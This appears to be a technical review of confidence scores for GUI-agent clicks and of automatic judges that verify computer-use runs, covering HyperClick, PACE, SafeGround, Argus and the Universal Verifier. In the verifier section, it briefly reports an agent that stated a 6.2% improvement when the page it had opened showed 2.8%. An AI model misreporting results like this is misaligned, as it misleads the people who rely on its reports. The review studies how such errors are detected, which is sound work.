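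Suppose a model never misses, spreads its clicks evenly over each box, and always states exactly the confidence that HyperClick's reward targets. Its average confidence is about 0.36 while every click is right, so its ECE is 0.64. A model that learned the target perfectly could therefore have a worse ECE than all three baselines. The problem is smaller if clicks land near the centre. If they scatter around it with a standard deviation of an eighth of the box's width and height, the average confidence is 0.80 and the ECE is 0.20.

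The effect depends heavily on the spread of the curve. For each setting, the table shows the two resulting target values and the accuracy the earlier version reported on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Spread, as a share of the box | Target at the middle of an edge | Average target over the box | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curve (every hit counts as 1) | 1 | 1 | 47.7% |
| 1/2 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 48.0% |
| 1/4 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 48.2% |
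| 1/6 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 45.7% |

The first row uses RLCR's binary target, so a developer can read its confidences as probabilities, and ECE correctly measures their calibration. The preferred setting is better by only half a percentage point, well within sampling error. For a developer who wants to know how likely a click is to work, the binary target looks like the better choice unless a direct comparison shows that its confidences rank clicks worse. The narrowest curve did noticeably worse, perhaps because it gives a hit near the edge almost the same target as a miss.

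Higher accuracy explains some of HyperClick's lower ECE. A model that stated full confidence in every click would have an ECE of 0.63 at the 37.2% accuracy of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an interface model from ByteDance, but 0.52 at HyperClick-7B's 48.2%. The remaining difference comes from HyperClick's less extreme confidences, though a model with the same accuracy could get an ECE near zero by stating 0.48 for every click.

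### Are the most confident clicks right?

Overconfidence is still visible on HyperClick's own scale. The target is at most 1 for a hit and always 0 for a miss, so an accurate estimate of the expected target can't exceed the chance of a hit. Clicks with a confidence of at least 0.95 should therefore hit at least 95% of the time. The paper reports what it calls average precision at several confidence cut-offs. This appears to be the share of hits among clicks at or above each cut-off. The table gives these shares for ScreenSpot-Pro.

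| Model | All clicks | At least 0.5 | At least 0.75 | At least 0.9 | At least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.2% | 37.6% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 40.4% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 38.3% | 29.5% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 30.0% |
| HyperClick-3B | 41.3% | 70.6% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| HyperClick-7B | 48.2% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 71.2% | 78.7% |

HyperClick's confidence is informative, since its confident clicks are right far more often than its average click. For the other two models, high confidence is almost unrelated to accuracy or goes with slightly lower accuracy. But HyperClick-7B is still overconfident in a way the shape of the target can't explain, because about 21% of its most confident clicks miss.

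A user also needs to know how many clicks pass each cut-off. These shares don't give that number, but they do limit it. HyperClick-3B gets 41.3% of all clicks right and 70.6% of those with a confidence of at least 0.5, so at most 58% of its clicks can reach that cut-off.

The model's stated confidence also varies between samples for the same click. HyperClick tested this by fixing the predicted point and sampling the confidence eight times at a temperature of 1.0. The variance, averaged over the whole benchmark, was 0.020 for the 3B model and 0.019 for the 7B model. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14, though the paper describes the confidence as stable. A click that typically gets 0.70 could easily get 0.56 or 0.84, enough to move it across a cut-off. Taking the most likely confidence each time, or averaging several samples, would reduce this variation.

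### Using confidence in place of labels

HyperClick needs a labelled box for every training example. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Reliable Negatives*, a paper from September 2026, use a model's existing confidence to improve its clicks without any boxes. They average the model's probabilities over only the k tokens that spell out the coordinates:

c = (1/k) × Σᵢ P(yᵢ | earlier tokens, screenshot, instruction)

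Including other tokens, such as brackets and descriptions, in the confidence estimate would hide the model's uncertainty about the coordinates. On ScreenSpot-V2, 71.5% of Qwen2.5-VL's coordinate tokens had a probability below 0.6, while 78.1% of its other tokens had a probability above 0.9. Choosing the most confident of 12 sampled clicks gave 83.9% accuracy when confidence was computed from the coordinate tokens alone, and 78.6% when it was computed from all tokens.

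The first method, Confidence-Anchored Learning (CAL), samples 16 clicks for an instruction and uses the one with the highest confidence in place of a label. Each click gets a reward of 1 if it lies within 0.05 of that point, with coordinates measured as fractions of the screen's width and height, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then trains the model on these rewards.

If the stand-in is wrong, CAL rewards the wrong clicks around it. The second method, Confidence-Anchored Negative Learning (CANL), therefore learns only from clicks far from the stand-in, which it treats as wrong. These clicks are usually wrong even when the stand-in is, because the right element covers so little of the screen. More than 95% of these negative labels were correct, compared with about half of the labels in CAL's mixture. CANL can still penalize a correct click when the stand-in is in the wrong place, but the label accuracy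 suggests this was rare.

The table shows accuracy before and after adaptation. UI-Vision is another benchmark of elements in desktop programs.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | CAL | CANL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82.1% | 88.9% | 88.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16.1% | 32.1% | 32.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.9% | 32.7% | 33.8% |
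| UI-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 12.0% | 17.2% | 18.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.0% | 18.6% | 20.1% |

These models adapted on the same screenshots and instructions they were later tested on, but without the answers. The gains don't seem to depend on this overlap, since the 3B model reached 33.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro with CANL after training on 5,000 examples from a separate dataset, GroundCUA. That little unlabelled data can hardly have taught the model much about professional software, so adaptation probably brings out an ability it already had. Labels still help a lot. HyperClick-7B, which uses them and starts from the same base model as CANL-7B, is about 14 points more accurate on ScreenSpot-Pro.

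The advantage of learning only from negatives is less certain. In a separate test of distance thresholds, the 3B model scored 33.2% with CAL and 33.7% with CANL on ScreenSpot-Pro at the same threshold as in the main experiment. Both figures are about a point higher than in the table, so results can vary between experiments by more than the difference between the two methods. CANL's accuracy on this benchmark ranged from 30.2% to 33.7% as the threshold changed, at least as wide a range as CAL's, although Liu and colleagues describe CANL as stable. The advantage is better supported on UI-Vision, where it was 1.3 and 1.5 points on more than 5,000 instructions.

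They also tried a graded reward that rises as a click gets closer to the stand-in. With this reward, accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 fell from 87.7% at the start of training to 85.2% by the end, whereas it reached 88.9% with the plain 0-or-1 reward. A graded target such as HyperClick's depends on the exact location of the centre, which the stand-in seldom marks.

Adaptation improves the clicks but may make the confidence less useful for flagging wrong ones. During training on ScreenSpot-V2, the model's confidence rose in wrong stand-ins as well as right ones. It stayed higher for the right ones, so it may still rank clicks well, but any cut-off chosen before adaptation would let more wrong clicks through. The wrong stand-ins also stayed about 0.40 of the screen away from the true target on average, and the model had no means of correcting them.

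The researchers tested whether better clicks lead to better runs on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks. GPT-4o chose each action and Qwen2.5-VL-3B turned it into coordinates. The agent completed 29 tasks (25.0%) with the original model, 35 (30.2%) after CAL and 34 (29.3%) after CANL. Gains of five or six tasks are encouraging but could be due to chance. About seven in ten tasks still failed, and these results don't show how many of those failures began with a bad plan.

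### From the click to the whole action

HyperClick acknowledges that its method covers grounding but not planning. In the web shop, the model could correctly give high confidence to a click on "View Order" even if the customer meant a different order. Actions such as scrolling, typing or stopping get no confidence estimate.

An earlier system, *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025), estimates confidence in whole actions. The researchers ran a phone agent, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, on real devices. GPT-4o acted as a critic, using a tool that reads the screen's layout. At each step, the critic proposed its own action and rated the agent's from 1 to 5. If the rating was below 5, the critic's action replaced the agent's so the run could continue past the mistake. In one example, the agent scrolled up when it should have opened a filter menu, a planning error that a confidence score for coordinates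 would miss. The researchers checked the recordings and then trained the agent to write each action followed by its rating.

The trained agent chose the right action in 95.9% of steps and completed 88.2% of tasks, compared with 61.4% and 14.3% for the original agent. Not all of this gain came from confidence training, because the trained agent had also learned from recordings of similar tasks and could get help when its confidence rating was low. The rating isn't a probability, since the agent learned it by imitating a critic's opinion and not by matching outcomes. The critic, GPT-4o, can also be wrong, and got 76.4% of steps right when it worked alone on these tasks.

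*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, from October 2026, replaces the critic with the outcome of the run. At every step, the agent writes an action and its confidence that the whole run will succeed. GRPO samples six runs of each task, and each step is labeled with its run's outcome. This requires no separate step labels or restarts, and the confidence covers both planning and execution. But the environments are all text: ALFWorld, TextWorld (a similar set of text games), and WebShop (a simulated shop).

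On ALFWorld, training lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Most of this improvement came from lowering confidence overall. Average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful runs. Ranking over the first three steps improved more modestly, with AUROC rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an agent trained without the confidence reward. On recorded WebShop runs, AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85, but the live WebShop test was inconclusive because the agent seldom succeeded.

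Much of the remaining error comes from a reward term meant to stop confidences from collapsing to 0 or 1. In one version, this term is 0.1 × 4q(1 − q), where q is the stated confidence, and it is largest at q = 0.5. The confidence that earns the highest expected reward is then (p + 0.2)/1.4 for a run with chance p of success, or 0.14 for a run with no chance. At the average success rate, this formula gives a confidence about 0.13 too high, close to the measured expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.115. Another version, which rewarded spread around the group's average confidence, had an ECE of 0.054.

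The same method could work on screens wherever a program can check the final state, though every label would require a live run. The agent would still need a separate confidence in each click. An accurate click in a run that is going to fail should get a low forecast, so the agent can't tell from the forecast alone whether to aim again or change its plan.

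## Do confidence scores for clicks hold on new models and screens?

HyperClick's developers trained it to output a confidence score. A developer can instead leave an existing grounding model unchanged and compute a score from its token probabilities or from repeated samples. Such a score may become unreliable when the model, application or screen changes.

A confidence cut-off that is safe on one set of screens can be unsafe on another, even if the score ranks clicks equally well on both. Kumar and colleagues measured the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 88.3% on ScreenSpot-V2 and 27.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro. If a cut-off accepted 90% of the right clicks and 30% of the wrong ones on both benchmarks, about 4% of the accepted clicks would be wrong on ScreenSpot-V2, compared with about 47% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

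### Why digits need different weights

Many grounding models write a click as text, for example x = 502 and y = 318, with one token per digit. Writing 602 instead of 502 moves the click 100 units, probably onto another element, while writing 508 moves it only 6 units and may still hit the right one. A plain average of the model's uncertainty over the digits gives the hundreds digit and the ones digit the same weight, even though an error in the hundreds digit moves the click much further.

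Place-aware coordinate entropy (PACE), which *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* introduced in September 2026, weights each digit by its place value. For a three-digit coordinate,

PACE = −(100 H₁ + 10 H₂ + H₃) / 111

where H₁, H₂ and H₃ are the entropies of the model's probabilities for the hundreds, tens and units digits. The full method pools the digits of x and y in the same way. The minus sign makes a higher score mean more confidence. PACE needs no training and no extra samples, but it does need token probabilities.

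The paper illustrates this with two clicks by the open model EvoCUA-8B in Stata, a statistics program. The table shows the entropies. The tens values were calculated from the published averages.

| Click | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.19 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Wrong | 2.06 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

The plain average makes the correct click look more doubtful than the incorrect one, and the weighted average fixes this. Asking the model whether its click was correct didn't help, because it gave "True" a probability of 0.98 for both clicks.

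The next table gives AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro for three open models.

| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence from 1 to 10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Spread of ten sampled clicks | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Entropy of all output tokens | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Plain average over the digits | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| PACE | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

On average, using the entropy of only the digits raised AUROC by 0.034 over using the entropy of all tokens, and weighting the digits added another 0.022. The exact weights hardly matter, since in a separate comparison the hundreds digit alone had an average AUROC of 0.847, against 0.851 for PACE. The lower digits matter more for near misses. When a wrong click was less than 50 pixels off, the unweighted average of the digits ranked clicks better than PACE on two of the three models. In the web shop, clicking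 the "Reorder" link instead of "View Order" beside it could be such a near miss.

Decimal places are also an imperfect measure of distance. If a model splits its probability between 499 and 501, the hundreds digit is split between 4 and 5, so PACE assigns high uncertainty even though the points are two units apart. If the split is between 440 and 450, the points are five times as far apart, but the weighted entropy is a tenth as large.

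In a wider test, PACE had a higher AUROC than the plain average for all eight models, by an average of 0.019 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.066 on ScreenSpot-V2. But the most confident clicks weren't always the most accurate. For UI-TARS-7B-DPO on ScreenSpot-Pro, 63.5% of the most confident fifth of clicks were right, compared with only 40.5% of the most confident twentieth.

Whether place weighting helps depends on how the model writes its coordinates. On phone screens of 924 × 2100 pixels, the thousands digit of a four-digit coordinate hardly varies. Giving that digit the largest weight raised AUROC by 0.020 over the plain average, while ignoring it raised AUROC by 0.061. Qwen2.5-VL-32B writes pixel coordinates whose scale changes with the screenshot, and place weighting lowered its AUROC by 0.012 and 0.025 on the two benchmarks. Other models put several digits into one token, so the digits have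 no separate entropies to weight.

### Sampling several clicks

*SafeGround*, from February 2026, needs only the clicks themselves. It samples ten clicks for the same instruction and sorts them into a grid of 14-pixel squares. It drops squares that hold less than about a third as many clicks as the fullest one, then joins neighbouring squares into regions. Each region gets a score s, the average share of clicks per square. Dividing these scores by their sum gives shares pᵢ for the M regions. The uncertainty is

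U = 0.6 (1 − Σ pᵢ²) + 0.2 H(p) / ln M + 0.2 (s₂ / s₁)

where H(p) is the entropy of the shares, and s₁ and s₂ are the two highest scores. Suppose seven samples fall in one square on "View Order" and three in one square on "Reorder". Then U is 0.51. An even split gives 0.70, and ten clicks in the same square give 0.02, the lowest possible value. That value would be the same if all ten were on "Reorder".

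On ScreenSpot-Pro, the AUROC of the spread score ranged from 0.63 for GTA1-7B to 0.82 for GUI-Actor-2VL-7B. The spread score beat the average token probability on all four models that provided one. But *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* found that the average token probability beat the spread score on all three of its models, with AUROCs of 0.76, 0.72 and 0.82.

Part of the disagreement may come from which click each study judged. *SafeGround* judges one of the ten samples, picked at random, while the later paper judges the click the model writes when it always takes the most likely token. When samples scatter, a random one is often wrong even if the most likely click is right, so spread should predict errors better in *SafeGround*. The choice of models also matters. The ratio s₂/s₁ was the best single component for GTA1-7B, with an AUROC of 0.62, but its AUROC for GUI-Actor-2VL-7B was 0.48,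 slightly worse than guessing.

### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

A user needs a cut-off to decide whether to accept a click with a spread of 0.51. The user sets the largest acceptable error rate among accepted clicks, and *SafeGround* finds the cut-off using labelled calibration clicks that the model hasn't trained on. For each possible cut-off, it counts the accepted clicks, n, and the wrong ones among them, X.

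The observed error rate X/n might be low by luck, so the method uses an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of X or fewer errors. If 20 of 100 accepted clicks are wrong, the bound is about 28%, so the cut-off meets a limit of 30% but not 25%. Strict limits need many labels. Even with no errors, a limit of 5% takes 59 accepted clicks to support, and a limit of 1% takes 299.

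The method keeps the loosest cut-off whose bound is within the limit. This weakens the guarantee, because the 95% assurance applies to one cut-off fixed in advance, and trying hundreds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. A developer could avoid the problem by picking the cut-off on one set of clicks and checking its bound on another. In 100 random splits of ScreenSpot-Pro, the average error rate stayed within the limit for every model. That is reassuring, but an average doesn't show that the limit held in at least 95 of the splits.

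When a click's uncertainty is above the cut-off, the system passes the instruction to a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro. Holo1.5-7B alone was right 52.4% of the time and Gemini alone 53.3%. With an error limit of 34%, the two together were right 58.7% of the time, presumably because they fail on different clicks. But this limit allows up to about a third of the accepted clicks to be wrong, and it doesn't cover Gemini's clicks. GTA1-7B couldn't meet any tested limit below 46%.

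Conformal prediction is a related way to turn calibration data into a guarantee. Suppose a developer wants a disk around each click to contain the centre of the correct element 90% of the time. They take 99 labelled clicks, measure the distance from each to the centre of its correct element, and use the 90th smallest distance as the radius. If a new click is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, its distance is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling within the radius.

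This argument works for any model and any pattern of errors, as long as the cases are exchangeable. Labelled clicks from last year's version of a shop's website aren't exchangeable with clicks on its redesigned pages. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so 90% overall could mean 99% on web forms and 60% in a drawing program. *SafeGround* drew its calibration and test clicks at random from the same benchmark, so it didn't test whether the guarantee holds when the application changes.

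### The same scores on four models

Argus, a benchmark that Kumar and colleagues released in June 2026, provides the broadest evidence on how confidence scores for clicks hold up across models and screens. It covers two general models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and two models specialised in interfaces, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B. It tests each model on four datasets, ScreenSpot-V2, ScreenSpot-Pro, UI-Vision and the desktop screens of OSWorld-G, for 16 combinations in total. In every test, the model makes one click based on one instruction and one screenshot.

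For each click, the researchers also collected five random samples, three clicks after rewording the instruction, and three after altering the image. They computed 27 scores. They used 20% of the labelled clicks to fit any score that needed it and the rest as test data, and repeated this over 50 random splits. The table gives AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro for five of the scores. The first comes from SAPLMA, a probe trained to recognize wrong clicks.

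| Score | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | POINTS-GUI-G-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state classifier (SAPLMA) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the whole output | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Agreement among sampled clicks | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The hidden-state classifier was consistently close to the best of the 27 scores, with an AUROC within about 0.02 of it in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ScreenSpot-V2, where it was 0.08 behind. The classifier also needs few labels. On ScreenSpot-Pro, its AUROC with about 160 labelled clicks was within 0.006 of its AUROC with twice as many.

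Agreement among samples is much less dependable. It worked well for the 7B version of Qwen but was useless for the 72B version. However, the larger model's AUROC was slightly higher than the smaller one's on ScreenSpot-V2 and OSWorld-G, so the drop can't be due only to scale, which is how Kumar and colleagues explain it.

To measure transfer, they ranked the 27 methods by AUROC within each combination of model and dataset, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The highest of the 120 pairwise correlations was 0.969, for POINTS-GUI-G-8B on OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro. The average was 0.79 when only the dataset changed and 0.69 when only the model changed. The overall average of 0.705 implies about 0.68 when both changed, so changing the dataset as well as the model lowers the correlation only slightly.

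These correlations probably overstate slightly how well the rankings hold. Some methods do badly everywhere, which makes the rankings agree but doesn't help anyone choose between the good ones. Two pairs of methods also have identical results, so the methods in each pair always rank together.

The 0.969 describes the order of the methods, not whether a fitted classifier or cut-off still works on a new combination. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each combination, and they suggest testing one on a combination it wasn't trained on as a next step. Until someone does, the evidence supports using the same method on a new application but refitting it there.

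### Moving to a closed model

Argus also includes GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight scores work without access to these models' internals, including stated confidence, agreement among samples, and agreement after changes to the instruction or image. Stated confidence was the best score in 6 of the 12 closed combinations, though it was the weakest kind of score on most of the open ones. In the other six closed combinations, the best score was the share of samples close to the model's main click.

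Kumar and colleagues compared the ranking of the eight scores on each closed model with their ranking on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, using the same dataset. The average correlation was 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.37. Between open models, the same eight scores had an average correlation of 0.62, so the smaller number of methods doesn't explain the drop.

The correlations average near zero, but they range from −0.76 to 0.88. Four of the 12 are statistically significant, while chance would produce fewer than one if the rankings were unrelated. Of those four, the two for Claude are positive and the two for GPT and Gemini are negative. So the open model's ranking was a good guide in some cases and nearly reversed in others, and a developer couldn't have known which beforehand. All 12 comparisons use the same open model, so a different one might be a better or worse guide. Rankings for the closed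 combinations also agreed poorly with one another, with an average correlation of 0.13.

The best single result in Argus, an AUROC of 0.966 for Gemini's stated confidence on ScreenSpot-V2, needs caution. Of 273 scored clicks, 125 had a low average risk and were right 95% of the time, while the other 148 had the maximum risk and were right 2% of the time. Kumar and colleagues take this as real self-knowledge, but they also report trouble with the format of Gemini's coordinates. Gemini was right on only 45% of this benchmark, compared with 88% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It also omitted its confidence in about half of all calls, roughly the same share as the clicks at maximum risk. If the analysis counted a missing confidence as maximum risk, the score may mostly have detected malformed replies. Detecting those would still be useful, but a simple format check could do it.

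### How big is a 90% disk?

Kumar and colleagues also built conformal disks around clicks. The simplest kind has the same radius for every click. For an adaptive kind, they divided each calibration distance by the click's uncertainty score and found the 90th percentile, q, of these ratios. A new click with uncertainty u gets a disk of radius q × u, so clicks with lower uncertainty get smaller disks.

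The summary of the paper says that adaptive disks can be 40–60% smaller. The four examples it reports shrink by only 20–35%:

| Model and dataset | Fixed radius (pixels) | Average adaptive radius (pixels) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, OSWorld-G | 743 | 481 | 35% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,469 | 1,076 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld-G | 837 | 620 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,124 | 900 | 20% |

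Even the smaller disks are too big to be very useful. One with a radius of 1,076 pixels is about as tall as a 4K screen. The scores can separate correct clicks from incorrect ones fairly well, but when a model misses, it often misses by a lot, and a disk that covers 90% of cases has to include most of those misses.

The evidence for a loss of coverage is weaker than it appears. For Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, disks meant to cover 95%, 90% and 80% of cases covered 92.6%, 88.4% and 79.5%. Kumar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a mismatch between calibration and test clicks. But they created both sets by splitting the same data at random, so the sets should be exchangeable. Their formula for the radius also leaves out the usual correction for small samples. With about 60 calibration clicks, as a 300-item test like Gemini's on ScreenSpot-V2 would provide, that omission alone would reduce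 coverage to about 93%, 89% and 79%.

A real change of screens would probably reduce coverage far more. The fixed radius needed for 90% coverage was between 132 and 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-V2 and between 833 and 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. A disk calibrated on ScreenSpot-V2 would therefore have less than a third of the radius needed on ScreenSpot-Pro.

### What has to be recalibrated

A developer who moves an open model to a new application can probably keep the scoring method, but needs labelled clicks from that application to refit the classifier, any correction that turns scores into probabilities, and the cut-off. A few hundred labelled clicks may be enough for a loose error limit, but a limit of 1% takes more, as the bound used by *SafeGround* shows. Settings in pixels, such as the 14-pixel squares or the radius of a disk, also need checking when the screen's resolution changes.

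A new model also requires a new comparison of methods. The first check for PACE is whether each digit has its own token and a fixed place value. Fine-tuning or compressing a model can also change its scores, so it is safer to treat the result as a new model.

Providers of closed models can also remove the token probabilities that some scores rely on. OpenAI stopped offering them for its reasoning models, and Google disabled them for Gemini 3. Recomputing the other scores isn't very expensive. Running the Argus tests on ScreenSpot-Pro cost about $86 for GPT-5.4 and $55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a projected $11 for Gemini. Developers will probably spend more on labelling the right element on each of their own screens.

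Adding a tool can matter as much as replacing the model. GPT-5.4 was right on 36.7% of ScreenSpot-Pro when it had to click immediately, and on 85.4% when it could crop the screenshot and zoom in. A confidence cut-off set without the zoom tool would be out of date once the tool was added, and the tool might prevent more errors than any confidence score could catch.

### What a single click leaves out

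In all these benchmarks, the instruction identifies the right element. The scores, like HyperClick's confidence, therefore don't cover the agent's decision about what to click.

The benchmarks also either count every miss equally or measure it by distance, and neither method reflects how much harm a miss does. In Argus, the score that best separated right clicks from wrong ones was also the best at ranking misses by distance in only 2 of the 16 open combinations. Even a perfect ranking by distance would rate a near miss that lands on "Reorder" as less serious than a click farther away on an empty part of the page, which does nothing.

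An error limit for single clicks doesn't translate directly into one for a whole run either. If an agent hands over 10% of its clicks and the doubtful ones fall at random, only about one 15-click task in five would finish without an interruption. Whether that is acceptable depends on how disruptive the interruptions are, so the agent needs a stopping rule that covers the whole run. The accepted clicks also aren't independent, since each one determines the next screen. After a wrong click, the agent may be on a page that wasn't in any calibration set, so the guarantee is least reliable once a run has started to go wrong.

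## How are automatic judges of interface runs trained and checked?

A box marked on a screenshot is enough to check whether a click hit the right element, but checking whether a whole run completed its task is much harder. Programmers can write a script that checks the final state, as they did for OSWorld, but every new task needs a new script. People can watch recordings, but this is slow. *UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names the difficulty of verifying outcomes as one of two main obstacles to better interface agents. Developers therefore often show the instruction and the record of the run to another model, called a judge or verifier, and ask whether the agent succeeded. A judge looks at what the agent did and what appeared on the screen, whereas calibrators are fitted to the agent's token probabilities.

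An automatic judge's verdicts are used as benchmark scores, as rewards for reinforcement learning and to filter training data, so any errors in them carry over into those uses. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025), for example, uses one critic for single actions and another for whole runs, and removes wrong steps from runs that otherwise went well. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating verdicts as the truth can bias what an agent learns, and corrects the rewards for the judge's expected errors. Two rates describe those errors. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs the judge accepts, and the miss rate is the share of successful runs it rejects.

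### Using doubt to choose training examples

Many judges are prompted large commercial models. *Enhancing GUI Agent with Uncertainty-Aware Self-Trained Evaluator* (2025) instead trains small models with a method called uncertainty-aware reinforced self-training (URST). The judge reads each run and writes out its reasoning and a verdict. URST uses the judge's uncertainty to select the most informative examples, then fine-tunes the judge on its own reasoning and verdicts. The process then repeats with the fine-tuned judge.

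A judge learns more from doubtful cases, if we measure doubt by how much its repeated verdicts disagree. Suppose a judge gives eight verdicts on a run with a known outcome. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, training has little to compare, as with GRPO. If five are right and three are wrong, training can favour the reasoning that led to the right verdicts over the reasoning that led to the wrong ones.

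URST uses this contrast through a simplified form of group policy optimization, the family of methods that includes GRPO. It learns from bad samples as well as good ones, whereas a judge trained only to imitate its correct verdicts would not learn from the three wrong ones. The paper claims that the resulting judge outperforms others on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of datasets, and that agents trained on the runs it selects perform better.

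None of this makes the verdict a calibrated probability. URST uses uncertainty to select the judge's training examples, which can make the judge more accurate without making its uncertainty match its error rate. Training for correct verdicts also tends to make repeated verdicts agree, even when they are wrong. If the judge gets a run wrong eight times out of eight, its verdicts show no disagreement, so this kind of selection would skip the cases in which the judge is most confidently wrong. Before treating "seven of eight verdicts were positive" as a probability, a developer has to check it against labelled runs.

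### Writing the checklist before watching the run

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, improved a judge without training it. Their Universal Verifier has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts around GPT-5.2. It first writes a rubric (a list of criteria with points) from the instruction alone. In early versions, one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had done.

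Early rubrics also included requirements that were not in the task. For a task to find a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its artists on Spotify, the rubric required ticket information and links. Another fix keeps an agent from losing points twice for one mistake. One agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name, and it picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

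The verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and examines the most relevant few for each, so it can find evidence in the middle of a long run. It scores the rubric once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots, and looks more closely where the two scores differ. In one run, this comparison exposed an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement when the page it had opened showed 2.8%. A separate pass looks for unwanted side effects, such as putting a product in the cart when the user only wanted to compare delivery times. These steps take a lot of computation. One typical run with 47 screenshots needed 65 model calls.

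The verifier returns a process score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no verdict on the outcome. An agent that does everything right but is stopped by a login wall can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. A process score of 0.8 means that the agent earned 80% of the points, and shouldn't be read as an 80% chance that it succeeded.

### Does the judge agree with people?

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues released CUAVerifierBench, a set of web runs by the agent Fara-7B with human labels. Their own experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled 106. The table compares the Universal Verifier with two older judges, each with its original model and with GPT-5.2. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer in one call, while WebJudge selects relevant screenshots and also reads the list of actions. Cohen's κ measures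 agreement beyond chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | κ, in-house | False positives | Misses | κ, Browserbase | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
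| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The paper emphasizes that false positive rates fell from at least 45% and 22% with the older judges to near zero with the Universal Verifier, and it credits the design instead of the model. On the in-house runs, however, switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 lowered their rates to 10% and 7%, so the newer model accounts for most of that fall. The Universal Verifier's design lets it accept few failures on those runs while rejecting fewer successes than the other GPT-5.2 judges. It also has far fewer false positives on the Browserbase runs.

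The Browserbase runs are the better guide to the verifier's accuracy, because the researchers tuned it on the in-house set. The in-house set also contains only about 60 failures, judging by the published rates, so accepting 1% of them means accepting roughly one run or less. On Browserbase, the verifier accepts 8% of failures, but Fara-7B succeeded in only about 17% of those runs. Of every 100 runs, the verifier would accept about 12 successes and 7 failures. More than a third of the runs it accepts would therefore be failures, which matters to anyone who uses it to select training data.

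Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, but this holds only for labels given after the annotators had read the verifier's reasoning. Two annotators judged each run before seeing the verifier's verdict and again after reading its reasoning. In the first round, the annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.57 but with the verifier at only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they counted as successes. In the second round, agreement with the verifier rose to 0.63 and the share of successes it rejected fell to 35%. The Browserbase figures in the table are much closer to the second-round results, so they seem to be based on labels that the verifier had influenced.

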